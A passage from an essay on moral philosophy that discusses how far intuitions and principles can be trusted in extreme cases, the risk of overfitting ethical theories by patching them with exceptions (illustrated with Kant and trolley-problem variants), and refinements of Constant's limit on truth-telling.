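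Philosophers who defend a strange conclusion often say that our intuitions are unreliable in strange cases. The experiments on the experience machine suggest they may well be right, but principles are unreliable there too, because people developed them by thinking about ordinary life. If both become ten times as uncertain in an extreme case, the best estimate stays at −2. Simple principles aren't necessarily reliable in extreme cases either. In the first section, the simplest reading of the low scores, that the goal equals the measure, was badly wrong at high scores.

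Testing theories only on ordinary cases doesn't solve this problem. Almost every serious moral theory tells us to keep our promises and not to rob people, so passing those tests does little to show which theory is right. Theories disagree most in extreme cases, where our judgments are also least reliable. Beckstead's advice to look at whole classes of cases helps, because a pattern of bad answers is harder to explain away than a single one. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, describes rejecting a theory after one counterexample as error-fragile, because one mistaken judgment could make us reject a true theory.

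Powers worries more about patching theories than about rejecting them. Kant's ethics requires us to treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, yet he accepted that husbands were superior to their wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how he reasoned, but she shows what his theory looks like with this belief added as an exception. The patched theory fits his neighbours' opinions better but gives worse answers, because the same exception would excuse unequal pay or keeping women out of public life. If we add an exception to a theory every time someone raises an objection, the theory can fit anything, and it can't help us discover that some of our opinions are mistaken.

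Powers proposes revising theories only in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of judgment. In one case that many philosophers discuss, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The same rule, roughly "harm one to save many", also generates the version in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Frances Kamm's version adds a tractor that will also kill the five unless the diverted trolley hits the one. Powers thinks someone building a model can ignore the tractor. She admits she can't say exactly when a rule is too complicated, and that some elaborate cases may matter for other reasons.

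Most arguments from extremes easily pass her test because they follow the simple rule of increasing the stated value. Parfit's enormous population and Hurka's bet are fantastic, so they deserve less weight by Weatherson's standard, but neither is complicated in the way Kamm's tractor case is. A theory's defender can't dismiss them as fussy exceptions, but can reasonably object that the numbers are beyond anything we can imagine.

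Powers's warning also applies to the limits that defenders add after an objection. A good limit should give sensible answers in cases that nobody had in mind when they proposed it. Constant devised his limit for the case of a murderer, and it also works for a burglar who asks where you keep your money, since the truth would injure whoever owns it. It fails for the dishonest employer and his accountant. Restricting it further to unjust injuries would fix that case and many similar ones, so this is probably a real improvement. If the next objection needed an exception just for accountants, that would be a reason to doubt the principle.
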